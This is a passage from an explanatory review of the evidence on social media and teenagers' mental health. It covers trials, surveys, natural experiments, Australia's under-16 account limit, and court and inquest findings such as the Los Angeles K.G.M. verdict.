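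The last of these supports the suspicion that very short trials make leaving look worse than it is. But the study does not reliably estimate the benefit, because families reported their own results and the month included a school holiday with good weather. Friends outside the study also kept their apps, which may have made participants feel more excluded than they would under a rule for everyone, such as Australia's age limit. Teenagers were more willing to accept restrictions that applied to all their friends.

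Researchers in Bradford, in northern England, have designed a trial around that problem. The IRL ("in real life") Trial, led by the psychologist Amy Orben and the public health doctor Dan Lewer, will recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. Orben said at its launch that she knew of no high-quality study that had substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), gives a target of 4,500 pupils in 10 to 12 schools and sets out the plan:

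1. Within each school, the researchers randomly assign whole year groups, so that most classmates face the same rules.
2. Pupils in half of the year groups install an app that allows an hour of social media a day in total and none between 9pm and 7am. WhatsApp and other messaging apps are exempt.
3. The other pupils install the same app, but it only records their use.
4. After six weeks, both groups answer a questionnaire on anxiety, the main outcome. The researchers also measure depression and well-being, among other things.

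No results exist yet. Enrolment was due to open in September 2026 and can continue until March 2027. The team hopes to finish its analysis by mid-summer 2027.

The trial may still miss an effect as small as those in adults. Pupils in the same year group tend to resemble one another, so each extra pupil from a group adds less information than a stranger would. Suppose there are 36 groups of 125 pupils and 1% of the variation in anxiety lies between groups. The 4,500 pupils are then worth about 2,000 independent ones:

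4,500 ÷ (1 + 124 × 0.01) ≈ 2,000

A trial of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.13 SD, or a somewhat smaller one if the researchers adjust for pupils' initial anxiety. Pupils will know whether their app is limiting them, so their expectations could affect their answers, as they could in the adult trials.

The app limits time on Instagram and TikTok without changing how they rank posts. To test ranking as well, researchers could give a third set of year groups the same one-hour daily limit with a chronological feed, but they would need the platforms' help to change the feed on phones.

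## Adolescent mental health in surveys, cohorts and natural experiments

Few trials have asked teenagers to give up social media, so the dispute about their mental health rests mostly on surveys, which compare heavy users with light ones; cohort studies, which follow the same young people for years; and natural experiments, which use events such as the arrival of fast internet in a town. Most studies find that heavy users have worse mental health than light users. Researchers disagree about how big the difference is, how much of it social media causes, and whether social media explains why young people's mental health worsened in many Western countries in the 2010s.

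### Haidt and Rausch's two questions

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, make the fullest case against the platforms. They separate two questions:

- The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use puts teenagers at substantially higher risk of depression and anxiety, or regularly exposes them to serious direct harms. Ordinary use in the United States is nearly five hours a day, including about two on YouTube.
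- The "historical trends question" is whether social media was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s.

People often confuse the question of whether social media explains the historical trend in adolescent mental health with the question of whether it harms individual teenagers. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that a report by the National Academies of Sciences did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent mental health "at the population level". That conclusion concerns the historical trend, and the same report has a long chapter on harms to individual teenagers.

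Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is not safe for adolescents and, less confidently, that it contributed substantially to the trend. They present seven lines of evidence:

1. Young people's own reports. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, 25% of American teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep. But 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.
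2. The views of parents, teachers and clinicians. The same Pew survey also questioned parents, 44% of whom named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health.
3. Company documents, including Instagram's internal surveys.
4. Cross-sectional studies, which compare heavy and light users at one moment.
5. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.
6. Trials in which people cut down or stop.
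7. Natural experiments, mostly on the spread of fast internet.

The first three lines are good evidence of direct harms such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), because victims know what happened to them. They are weaker evidence about depression. Haidt and Rausch compare social media to a food allergy, whose effects appear within minutes and which people have many chances to notice. The comparison is plausible for a bad mood after an hour of scrolling, but a girl whose depression developed over two years hasn't had repeated chances to notice what caused it.

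Haidt and Rausch argue that readers should judge the case as a civil jury would, by asking whether harm is more likely than not. They say an unnecessary age limit would only make children wait until 16 to use social media, whereas failing to act on a real harm would leave millions of them with more mental illness.

*World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media*, a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, criticizes this reasoning and much else in the chapter. Schimmack had no time to read the chapter, so most of the post is a review he had the AI model Claude write, drawing on his textbook on well-being. Its objections are therefore only as strong as their logic. One is that wrongly blaming social media could also do harm if it distracts politicians from housing, jobs and inequality. The chapter does not examine those as rival explanations.

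### The same correlation as trivial and as large

Amy Orben, who now leads the Bradford trial, and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski argued in 2019 that the association between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being was too small to warrant a change in policy. Others see a public health problem in similar figures, and the two sides can disagree even when they cite the same number.

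In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other:

0.13² = 0.017

Differences in social media use therefore go with only 1.7% of the differences in depression between people, which sounds trivial.

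Assume that use and depression scores both follow a bell curve, and that the tenth of teenagers with the worst scores count as depressed. With a correlation of 0.13, about 13.7% of very heavy users (at the 93rd percentile for use) would be depressed, compared with 6.8% of very light users (at the 7th). The very heavy users' risk is twice as high, which sounds large.

Both descriptions are correct. The first is small because most teenagers are far from the extremes and many other things affect depression. The second is large because it compares the extremes, though 86 in 100 very heavy users would still not be depressed. It could be reasonable both for a health ministry to care about the doubled risk and for a parent to be reassured that most very heavy users would not be depressed. Neither figure shows whether social media caused the difference.

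Haidt and Rausch prefer comparisons between extremes. Their main example is a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to have symptoms of depression as girls who spent less than one. In the same data, sleeping under seven hours was associated with 2.45 times the risk, and poverty with 1.22 times. These ratios of proportions are not adjusted for other differences between the groups. Depression also keeps people awake, so the sleep figure, like the social media figure, does not measure a causal effect.

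### Narrowing the question to girls and depression

Hancock's team reported a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Haidt and Rausch say that studies reporting near-zero correlations "blend" things that researchers should keep apart, such as boys and girls, social media and other screens, and depression and general well-being.

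They make the same complaint about Orben and Przybylski, whose measures of well-being included whether a child "shares readily with other children". Jean Twenge and colleagues re-analysed the data, looking only at social media use and symptoms of anxiety and depression. The typical association was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys, where a negative number means heavier users were worse off.

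The review on Replication Index replies that anyone can find a larger effect by narrowing the sample and the outcome to where the signal is strongest. This objection is fair for the −0.20, because Twenge's team chose its narrower comparison after the original results were out. It applies less to the 0.13 and 0.18, because Hancock's team had reported those itself and depression in girls was already the main concern. But a narrower analysis supports only a narrower conclusion, and an association of −0.04 gives little reason to think that hours on social media are making boys depressed.

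### Reverse causation

Candice Odgers, a psychologist and the best-known critic of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that when studies find a link over time between social media use and mental health problems, they suggest that young people who already have these problems use social media more, or use it differently.

Researchers test whether depression leads to social media use by measuring both at least twice. If use in one year predicts worse depression the next, even among teenagers who began with similar symptoms, depression alone cannot explain the link. Haidt and Rausch say the three studies Odgers cited do not support her conclusion. One measured emailing and direct messages rather than time on social media. Another was Hancock's meta-analysis, in which earlier distress did not predict later use. The third found that depression predicted later use,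 but only among girls, and Haidt and Rausch say it also found that use predicted later depression.

Haidt and Rausch's examples include a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy social media use predicted later increases in symptoms. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which follows a large group of American children, increases in use came before increases in depression. Other researchers using the same data found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. However, a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues found that use did not predict later symptoms in either boys or girls. Haidt and Rausch mention this study in an endnote and say they have asked for the data.

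The cohort evidence counts against the view that social media use and depression are linked only because depressed teenagers go online more. It doesn't establish that social media causes depression, because something else could cause both. For example, a boy whose friends drop him in September may spend October on his phone and be depressed by January. His phone use would predict his depression even if it played no part in causing it.

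The Replication Index review argues that neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry and feel low, confounds every line of evidence in the chapter because neurotic girls both use social media more and get depressed more. That claim is too broad, because random assignment spreads neurotic people evenly across the groups in a trial, and a lasting trait cannot easily explain why a child's symptoms rise soon after the child starts using social media more.

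Age may matter too. Haidt and Rausch cite one study in which the association was strongest for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and conclude that countries should set the minimum age at 16 or higher. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access.

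### Life satisfaction in 47 countries

Most of this research comes from a few rich countries. PISA, a survey of 15-year-olds best known for its school tests, covers a much wider range of countries. In 2022 it asked more than 270,000 students in 47 countries how many hours a day they spent on social media and how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10.

The *World Happiness Report* (Helliwell et al.) compares students who used social media for more than seven hours a day with those who used it for less than one. In Western Europe, the heavy users were less satisfied by almost a point among girls and just under half a point among boys. In the other 35 countries, the gap for girls was a little over half as large as in Western Europe, and there was practically no gap for boys.

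Life satisfaction varies widely around the averages. In a chapter by Twenge and two co-authors, the heaviest users of social media were more likely than light users to give their lives a low score, but also more likely to give a perfect 10. The same was true of students who used no social media, perhaps because some were busy with friends and sport while others had nobody to message. Average satisfaction was highest among students who used social media for less than an hour a day.

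Students who spent time online on communication, news, learning or making content tended to be more satisfied, while those who spent it on social media, games or browsing for fun tended to be less satisfied. Students who spent very large amounts of time on any of these activities tended to be less satisfied.

School belonging, the feeling of being accepted at school, was much more strongly associated with life satisfaction than social media use was. Among British and Irish girls, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile for belonging was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from the 90th to the 10th percentile for social media use. Across all 47 countries, the gain was six times as large.

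The comparison shows that much of the difference between contented and miserable teenagers has little to do with hours online. The ratio doesn't mean that a school programme would do six times as much good as a limit on phones, because both answers describe feelings on the same day, and a girl may feel that she doesn't belong because she is unhappy. Heavy use may also weaken a teenager's sense of belonging, in which case some of the apparent benefit of belonging would be an effect of social media.

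A separate chapter covers problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control. It was associated with lower life satisfaction and more psychological complaints in all 43 countries studied, and the association grew stronger between 2018 and 2022. It was generally worse for teenagers from poorer families. But losing control of a habit is itself distressing, so questions about problematic use may partly measure the unhappiness they seem to predict.

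### Platforms with algorithmic feeds in Latin America

Nearly all of this evidence is about social media as a whole. The finding most relevant to ranking comes from Latin American surveys that asked about particular platforms. Helliwell and colleagues report that people who used platforms built for communication were more satisfied with their lives. For platforms that rely on algorithmic feeds and influencers, the association with life satisfaction was negative at high levels of use. A chapter on the Middle East and North Africa found a similar pattern, with the worst associations for platforms where people mostly watch and where the material is mostly visual and often comes from influencers.

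This pattern is consistent with engagement-ranked feeds making people unhappy, but several other explanations fit it equally well. A messaging app is useful only to someone with people to message, so its heavy users probably have more friends to begin with. People who are lonely or out of work have more time to watch videos. The platforms also differ in many ways besides ranking. A feed of strangers' holidays and perfect skin might make viewers feel inadequate even if it showed the newest posts first.

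Comparing users who see a ranked feed with users of the same app who see a chronological one would remove most of these differences. Researchers have run such experiments to study adults' politics, but the Latin American data don't include this comparison.

### Why the trend is uneven

If social media explains the decline in young people's mental health, the decline should appear wherever teenagers adopted it. Haidt and Rausch point out that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with PISA data, and that loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 between 2012 and 2018.

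In the Gallup World Poll, which covers people of all ages, life satisfaction among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has fallen by almost a point out of ten over the past decade. These four countries ranked between 122nd and 133rd out of 136 for the change in under-25s' happiness since 2006–2010. But in eight of ten world regions, with about 90% of the world's population, young people now rate their lives higher than in 2006–2010, either in absolute terms or relative to older people. Latin America has both heavy social media use and high youth well-being.

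The two sets of figures don't contradict each other outright, because they cover different ages and years. A dip between 2015 and 2018 can occur within a longer rise. Life satisfaction could also rise with incomes even as more teenagers became depressed. Still, the Gallup figures are some evidence against the idea that the same apps do the same damage everywhere.

The association between social media use and unhappiness is stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, so social media may do more harm there. But Helliwell and colleagues find the difference too small to account for the large falls in happiness in those countries. They conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries but clearly not all of it.

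Schimmack argues in Replication Index that if young men's happiness has fallen nearly as much as young women's, while the association with social media is often missing in men, something else must be lowering both. Haidt and Rausch could answer that social media harmed even teenagers who didn't use it, because teenagers as a group began spending less time together in person. That may be true, but supporting it takes different evidence, because comparing users with non-users in the same school can't detect a harm that reaches both.

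### From individual effects to a national rate

Haidt and Rausch also estimate that if young adults cut down on social media for two weeks, their rate of clinical depression would fall by about a third. The calculation starts from a well-being questionnaire with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. They take an improvement of 0.22 SD, or about 1.5 points, from a pooled analysis of trials.

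If scores are normally distributed, 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone gains 1.5 points, that share falls by about a third, to 5.0%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the effect size of 0.22 SD. With the 0.06 SD that Allcott and colleagues found when adults left Facebook, the share would fall by only about a tenth, to 6.8%. Both estimates assume that volunteers in short trials resemble everyone else and that a better questionnaire score means less illness.

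The true figure could also be higher, because people in trials leave the platforms while their friends stay. Even if a rate falls when people cut down today, that would not by itself show what raised it in 2012. The Replication Index review notes that alcohol harms people on a massive scale without explaining any recent trend in young people's mental health.

### Three official reviews with different sources

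The official reviews that politicians turn to for a settled answer disagree. In another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three of them, from the American Psychological Association, the US Surgeon General and the National Academies. The reviews cited similar kinds of research but had less than 1% of their sources in common, according to Helliwell and colleagues. The reviews also differed in how accurate their citations were, how open they were about limitations and how strongly their conclusions were worded.

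According to the AI review on Replication Index, only 4 of 617 papers appeared in all three, and 59 of the 355 papers on the topic used a design that could support a causal claim. The National Academies did best and the American Psychological Association worst, according to the same review.

All three committees should have found the strongest studies, and those should have been largely the same ones. Still, a small overlap is less damning than it sounds, because three committees could expect to have only about one paper in common if each picked 200 at random from a field of 3,000. Przybylski is also a party to the dispute, having argued since 2019 that the associations are too small to act on, so someone outside it should repeat the comparison.

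### Facebook's arrival on American campuses

Natural experiments can come closer to showing causation. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could compare the change in students' symptoms at colleges that had just received it with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. Germano and colleagues applied the same method, difference-in-differences, to Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Haidt and Rausch report that in the college study, symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook arrived.

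The advantage of this design over deactivation studies is that Facebook reached a whole campus at about the same time, so the estimate includes the effects of everyone joining together, such as the exclusion felt by students who stayed off it. The main risk is that Facebook did not choose the order of colleges at random, so the method works only if mental health at the early and late colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook.

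The result is weak evidence about the effects of ranking, because Facebook was then a text-based website that college students used on a computer, and it had no News Feed until September 2006. If it made students more depressed, it did so without an algorithm choosing which posts they saw. This supports the claim that social media can do harm, and gives reason to doubt that a chronological feed would prevent it.

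### The spread of fast internet

Other researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet, which reached some areas years before others, as a natural experiment. Haidt and Rausch reason that before high-speed internet arrived, photographs and videos loaded too slowly for people to spend long on social media.

| Where | What researchers found after fast internet arrived |
|---|---|
| Germany | Worse self-reported mental health |
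| Italy | More mental disorders diagnosed in hospital |
| Spain | More mental health diagnoses among adolescents, especially girls |
| United States | Higher suicide rates |
| England | Lower well-being among adolescents, especially those online for more than five hours a day |
| United States, teenagers, 2009–2019 | More suicidal behaviour, alongside cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction in girls and less sleep in boys |
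| United States, 2000–2008 | Better physical and mental health and fewer suicides |

The agreement between countries and types of record is impressive, since hospital diagnoses don't depend on what people believe about their phones. But a fast connection also brings games, pornography, gambling and online work, so the harm may not come from social media. The English and later American studies come closest to showing that social media is responsible, because the harm was associated with social networking in the English study and with cyberbullying in the American one.

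The study in the last row, the exception, attributes the improvement in health to broadband creating jobs and reducing poverty. Haidt and Rausch cite this as a reason to set the study aside. But if broadband changes mental health through the local economy, it can do so in the other studies too. Economic gains might hide some of the harm from social media, while job losses caused by new technology might add to it.

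Another chapter of the *World Happiness Report* uses internet speed to study internet use and well-being in 30 European countries from 2016 to 2024. Unhappy people may go online more, so a plain comparison could mislead. The researchers instead used only the differences in use that local speeds could explain, assuming that speed affects happiness only through use. More use then went with much lower well-being for Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s on), moderately lower well-being for millennials, no clear change for middle-aged people and a slight gain for baby boomers. Ordinary comparisons did not show the overall harm. The assumption is hard to check, because places with fast connections may also have higher rents or more competitive schools, which would mostly burden young people.

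Helliwell and colleagues also report from this chapter that internet use was associated with higher well-being where few of a person's peers used social media, and with lower well-being as more of them did. This fits the argument that part of the harm comes from everyone being on the platforms.

### Australia's under-16 limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies faced fines of up to A$49.5 million for failing to comply, while children and parents faced no penalty. The law looked like the test researchers had lacked, because a whole age group would lose its accounts at the same time.

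Australia's law restricting social media for children does not ban the platforms' content. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* explains that even if the law worked perfectly, a 14-year-old could still watch YouTube without an account, although it would be harder for YouTube to personalize the feed.

The country's internet regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later, and published the results in *Early days, early insights* (2026). Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the survey, which news reports call the "Stanford study". The figures for daily use come from *Study* (2026), a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

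| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child used social media daily or more often | about 60% | about 58% |
| Child agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
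| Parent did not know the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, well-being and psychological distress did not change, but children used messaging apps and online games more often than before. When asked directly, 65.4% of the children said the law had not affected them, 19.9% described a negative impact and 11.5% a positive one.

These results can't settle whether leaving social media improves mental health, because so few children left. Suppose that every child who stopped using the restricted platforms improved by 0.22 SD, the figure Haidt and Rausch use. The share of children using them fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the average improvement would be:

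0.044 × 0.22 ≈ 0.01 SD

A survey of 803 children can reliably detect an average change as small as about 0.1 SD if each child's two answers correlate at roughly 0.6. It would therefore have detected no change even if Haidt and Rausch were entirely right. eSafety says it is too early to assess whether the policy can achieve its aims.

The change was small mainly because enforcement was weak. Half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The surveys had no comparison group of children not covered by the law. Homework increased between the two surveys, probably because the first took place near the end of the school year. The time of year may have affected other answers too.

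### A comparison at the sixteenth birthday

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a regression discontinuity design, with teenagers just over the age limit of 16 as the comparison group for those just under it. The two groups differ little except that the law covers only the younger one, so if the law worked, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

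A study that followed 408 adolescents detected no jump in daily use or time spent. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but the most common kind only asked them to state their age. Depending on the platform, between 9% and 29% had used somebody else's account, according to HMRI's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds*.

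The study could have missed a moderate effect. Barnes and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. For time spent, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, but only a 40–75% chance of detecting one between 0.3 and 0.4 SD.

The figures for wider age groups offer weak evidence of an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Time spent fell slightly for the younger group, from about two and a half hours a day to two, according to the conversion in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*. But half of the widening gap came from teenagers whom the law did not restrict, and there was no matching break at 16. Comparing teenagers just above and below 16 could also understate the ban's effect. A girl who has just turned 16 has mostly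 15-year-old friends, and if they left Instagram, she might use it less too.

### The dispute over the early results

Haidt, Rausch and Ravi Iyer replied in *Time* that platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children, and that account ownership should keep falling as enforcement tightens. Critics in *Education Next*, who say they want the law to succeed, accuse Haidt of changing the measure of success from time on screens to the number of accounts. The regulator's first survey did not ask how many hours children spent on social media, so it cannot show whether that time fell. Removals can also include accounts that children no longer used or soon replaced.

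Parents and children were much more positive in an Ipsos poll for the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit. According to FOSI's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), a majority reported benefits for children's mental health, though half of the children had kept at least some accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the regulator's 11.5%. People asked whether a popular measure has helped may say yes out of hope, whereas the regulator also compared children's answers to the same well-being questions before and after. According to Michael West Media's *‘A bit messy’* (2026), reports of cyberbullying and image-based abuse had also shown little sign of falling after six months.

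Later evidence looks much the same. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* compared 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, surveyed in July 2026, with a group surveyed in February 2024. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 of the 136 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, and daily use was similar to the earlier group's. The sample is small and the two groups contained different people, but the later survey took place more than seven months after the law began.

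The regulator is investigating whether Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube have broken the law, and in June the government said it would double the maximum fine. Barnes and colleagues planned to survey their participants again in December 2026, and eSafety will keep surveying children until late 2027. If stricter checks push most under-16s off the platforms, those surveys could test whether children benefit more from leaving when their peers leave too. They could not show whether ranking had caused any harm, because the children would lose their accounts, their friends' posts and their personalized feeds at the same time.

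## Courts, inquests and inquiries into particular harms

Surveys and natural experiments compare large groups of people, while courts and official inquiries investigate what happened to particular people. Several have concluded that a platform contributed to a harm, and these findings are the closest thing in this dispute to a harm attributed to a recommender system. But the courts and inquiries asked different questions, applied different standards of proof and mostly blamed something other than the ranking of posts.

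| Proceeding | Question | Standard | Main thing blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission on Myanmar, 2018 | What part did Facebook play in spreading hatred? | Reasonable grounds | Users' posts and slow moderation |
| Molly Russell inquest, 2022 | How did she die? | More likely than not | Online content, some of it chosen by algorithms |
| Los Angeles jury, 2026 | Did negligent design harm one user? | More likely than not | Design features and missing warnings |
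| New Mexico jury, 2026 | Did Meta mislead consumers? | More likely than not | Claims about safety |
| European Commission on TikTok, 2026 | Did TikTok assess and reduce risks? | Preliminary finding | Several design features, including recommendations |

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

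The mission applied a standard of reasonable grounds, which requires enough reliable information for a prudent person to reach the conclusion and is lower than the standard in a criminal court. It did not estimate how much Facebook posts had added to the violence, and asked for an independent examination of that question. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, when he told reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

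Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. Alex Warofka, a product policy manager, accepted BSR's conclusion that before that year the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". This admission concerned moderation, and Reuters had found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The company did not admit that its ranking had spread the hatred.

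Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argued that Facebook's algorithms had amplified calls for violence and that Meta had substantially contributed to what the Rohingya suffered. Amnesty drew on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on the documents Frances Haugen disclosed, including a 2019 memo that named "core product mechanics", such as recommendations and optimizing for engagement, as a significant reason hate speech flourished on Facebook.

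The memo is good evidence of what some staff believed about Facebook worldwide, but it dates from two years after the expulsions. Nobody has published figures separating the people in Myanmar who saw hateful posts because of the ranking from those who saw them because they followed the monks and soldiers who wrote them. A chronological feed would also have shown the posts to those followers. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update cannot have set off the campaign, because the company introduced it five months later.

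### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, including some 2,100 on depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". Walker said this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

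That phrase reflects the legal test. A coroner in England and Wales decides whether something more probably than not made a contribution to a death that was more than minimal, negligible or trivial. It need not be the main cause, and a coroner may not determine anyone's civil or criminal liability.

Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. A Pinterest executive told the inquest that the site had not been safe when she used it, while a Meta executive defended many of the Instagram posts as suitable for teenagers. The inquest blamed both the posts and the way the platforms selected them, but it did not try to estimate how many of the 2,100 posts she would have seen in a chronological feed.

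### How American law steered lawsuits away from ranking

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Families of people killed in attacks tried to get around it by arguing that a recommendation is the platform's own act.

| Case | Harm | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook*, 2019 | Hamas attacks in Israel | Section 230 covers recommendations |
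| *Twitter v. Taamneh*, 2023 | Islamic State attack in Istanbul | The platforms had not aided the attack |
| *Anderson v. TikTok*, 2024 | Death of a 10-year-old girl after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video | Section 230 does not cover TikTok's own recommendations |
| *M.P. v. Meta*, 2025 | 2015 shooting at a church in Charleston | Section 230 bars the claim |
| *Patterson v. Meta*, 2025 | 2022 shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo | Section 230 bars the claim, by three votes to two |

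In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the algorithms had treated Islamic State's videos like any others, and in a companion case against Google it declined to interpret Section 230. Lower appeals courts decided the other cases. Judges made all these rulings before any trial, so no jury weighed whether recommendations had caused the violence. *Anderson*, the families' one success, established only that the girl's mother could sue.

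Another approach was to sue over an app's design instead of its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Lawyers for teenagers later took the same approach to features that make an app hard to put down. They could get their cases to a jury, but only by saying as little as possible about which posts the app selected.

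### The Los Angeles verdict

The first such case to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026), leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) had sent the case to trial the previous November. She wrote that Meta could argue that the content K.G.M. viewed had caused her injuries, but that K.G.M. had offered evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were also a substantial factor.

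The features included Instagram's infinite scroll and YouTube's autoplay, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical article from an American think tank. K.G.M.'s lawyers also complained about recommendation systems that kept choosing material to hold her attention, according to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. But the court told jurors they could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to her. They could hold YouTube liable for playing another video automatically, but not for which video it chose.

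On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to three questions about Instagram, set out in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), and to the same questions about YouTube:

1. Was the company negligent in the design or operation of the platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?

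The jury also found that the companies should have warned users of the danger. It set compensation at $3 million, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). It found that both had acted with malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Jurors could award compensation if they thought the claim more likely true than not, but California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice.

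On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube did too, according to 1290 WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

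### What a "substantial factor" means

A company can be liable for negligence without being the sole cause of an injury, as a lawyer explains in an analysis of the case (Thomson Reuters, 2026). California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. The jury had to decide only whether the contribution passed that threshold, whereas a researcher would estimate its size and report a margin of error.

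Courts distinguish between general causation, which is whether social media can cause such harm in anyone, and specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular plaintiff. Scientific evidence bears mainly on general causation. In September 2025 the companies asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, but she let ten testify because she considered their methods reliable, according to Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. Her ruling means jurors may hear the experts' opinions, but it does not establish that those opinions are correct.

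Some arithmetic shows how little population figures can settle about one person. If a tenth of teenagers are depressed, Hancock's pooled correlation implies rates of about 13.7% among very heavy social media users and 6.8% among very light ones. Suppose, generously to the plaintiffs, that social media causes the entire difference. The share of depressed heavy users who would otherwise have been well is then:

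(13.7 − 6.8) ÷ 13.7 ≈ 50%

A jury that knew only that a depressed teenager was a very heavy user of social media would have about an even chance of judging correctly whether that use caused the depression. It would need other evidence to decide, such as medical records, the order of events and the teenager's own account. Social media might also have deepened the depression of a teenager who would have been depressed anyway, and a jury could reasonably call that a substantial factor.

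The verdict about K.G.M. can't safely be generalized to other users either. The jury could be right about her even if Instagram harms one girl in a thousand and mildly benefits the rest. She was not a random user, since people whom Instagram has helped do not sue it. The features the jury could consider are also different from engagement ranking. A chronological feed can scroll endlessly too, so the verdict gives no direct reason to think that switching to one would have protected her.

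### The case against the verdict

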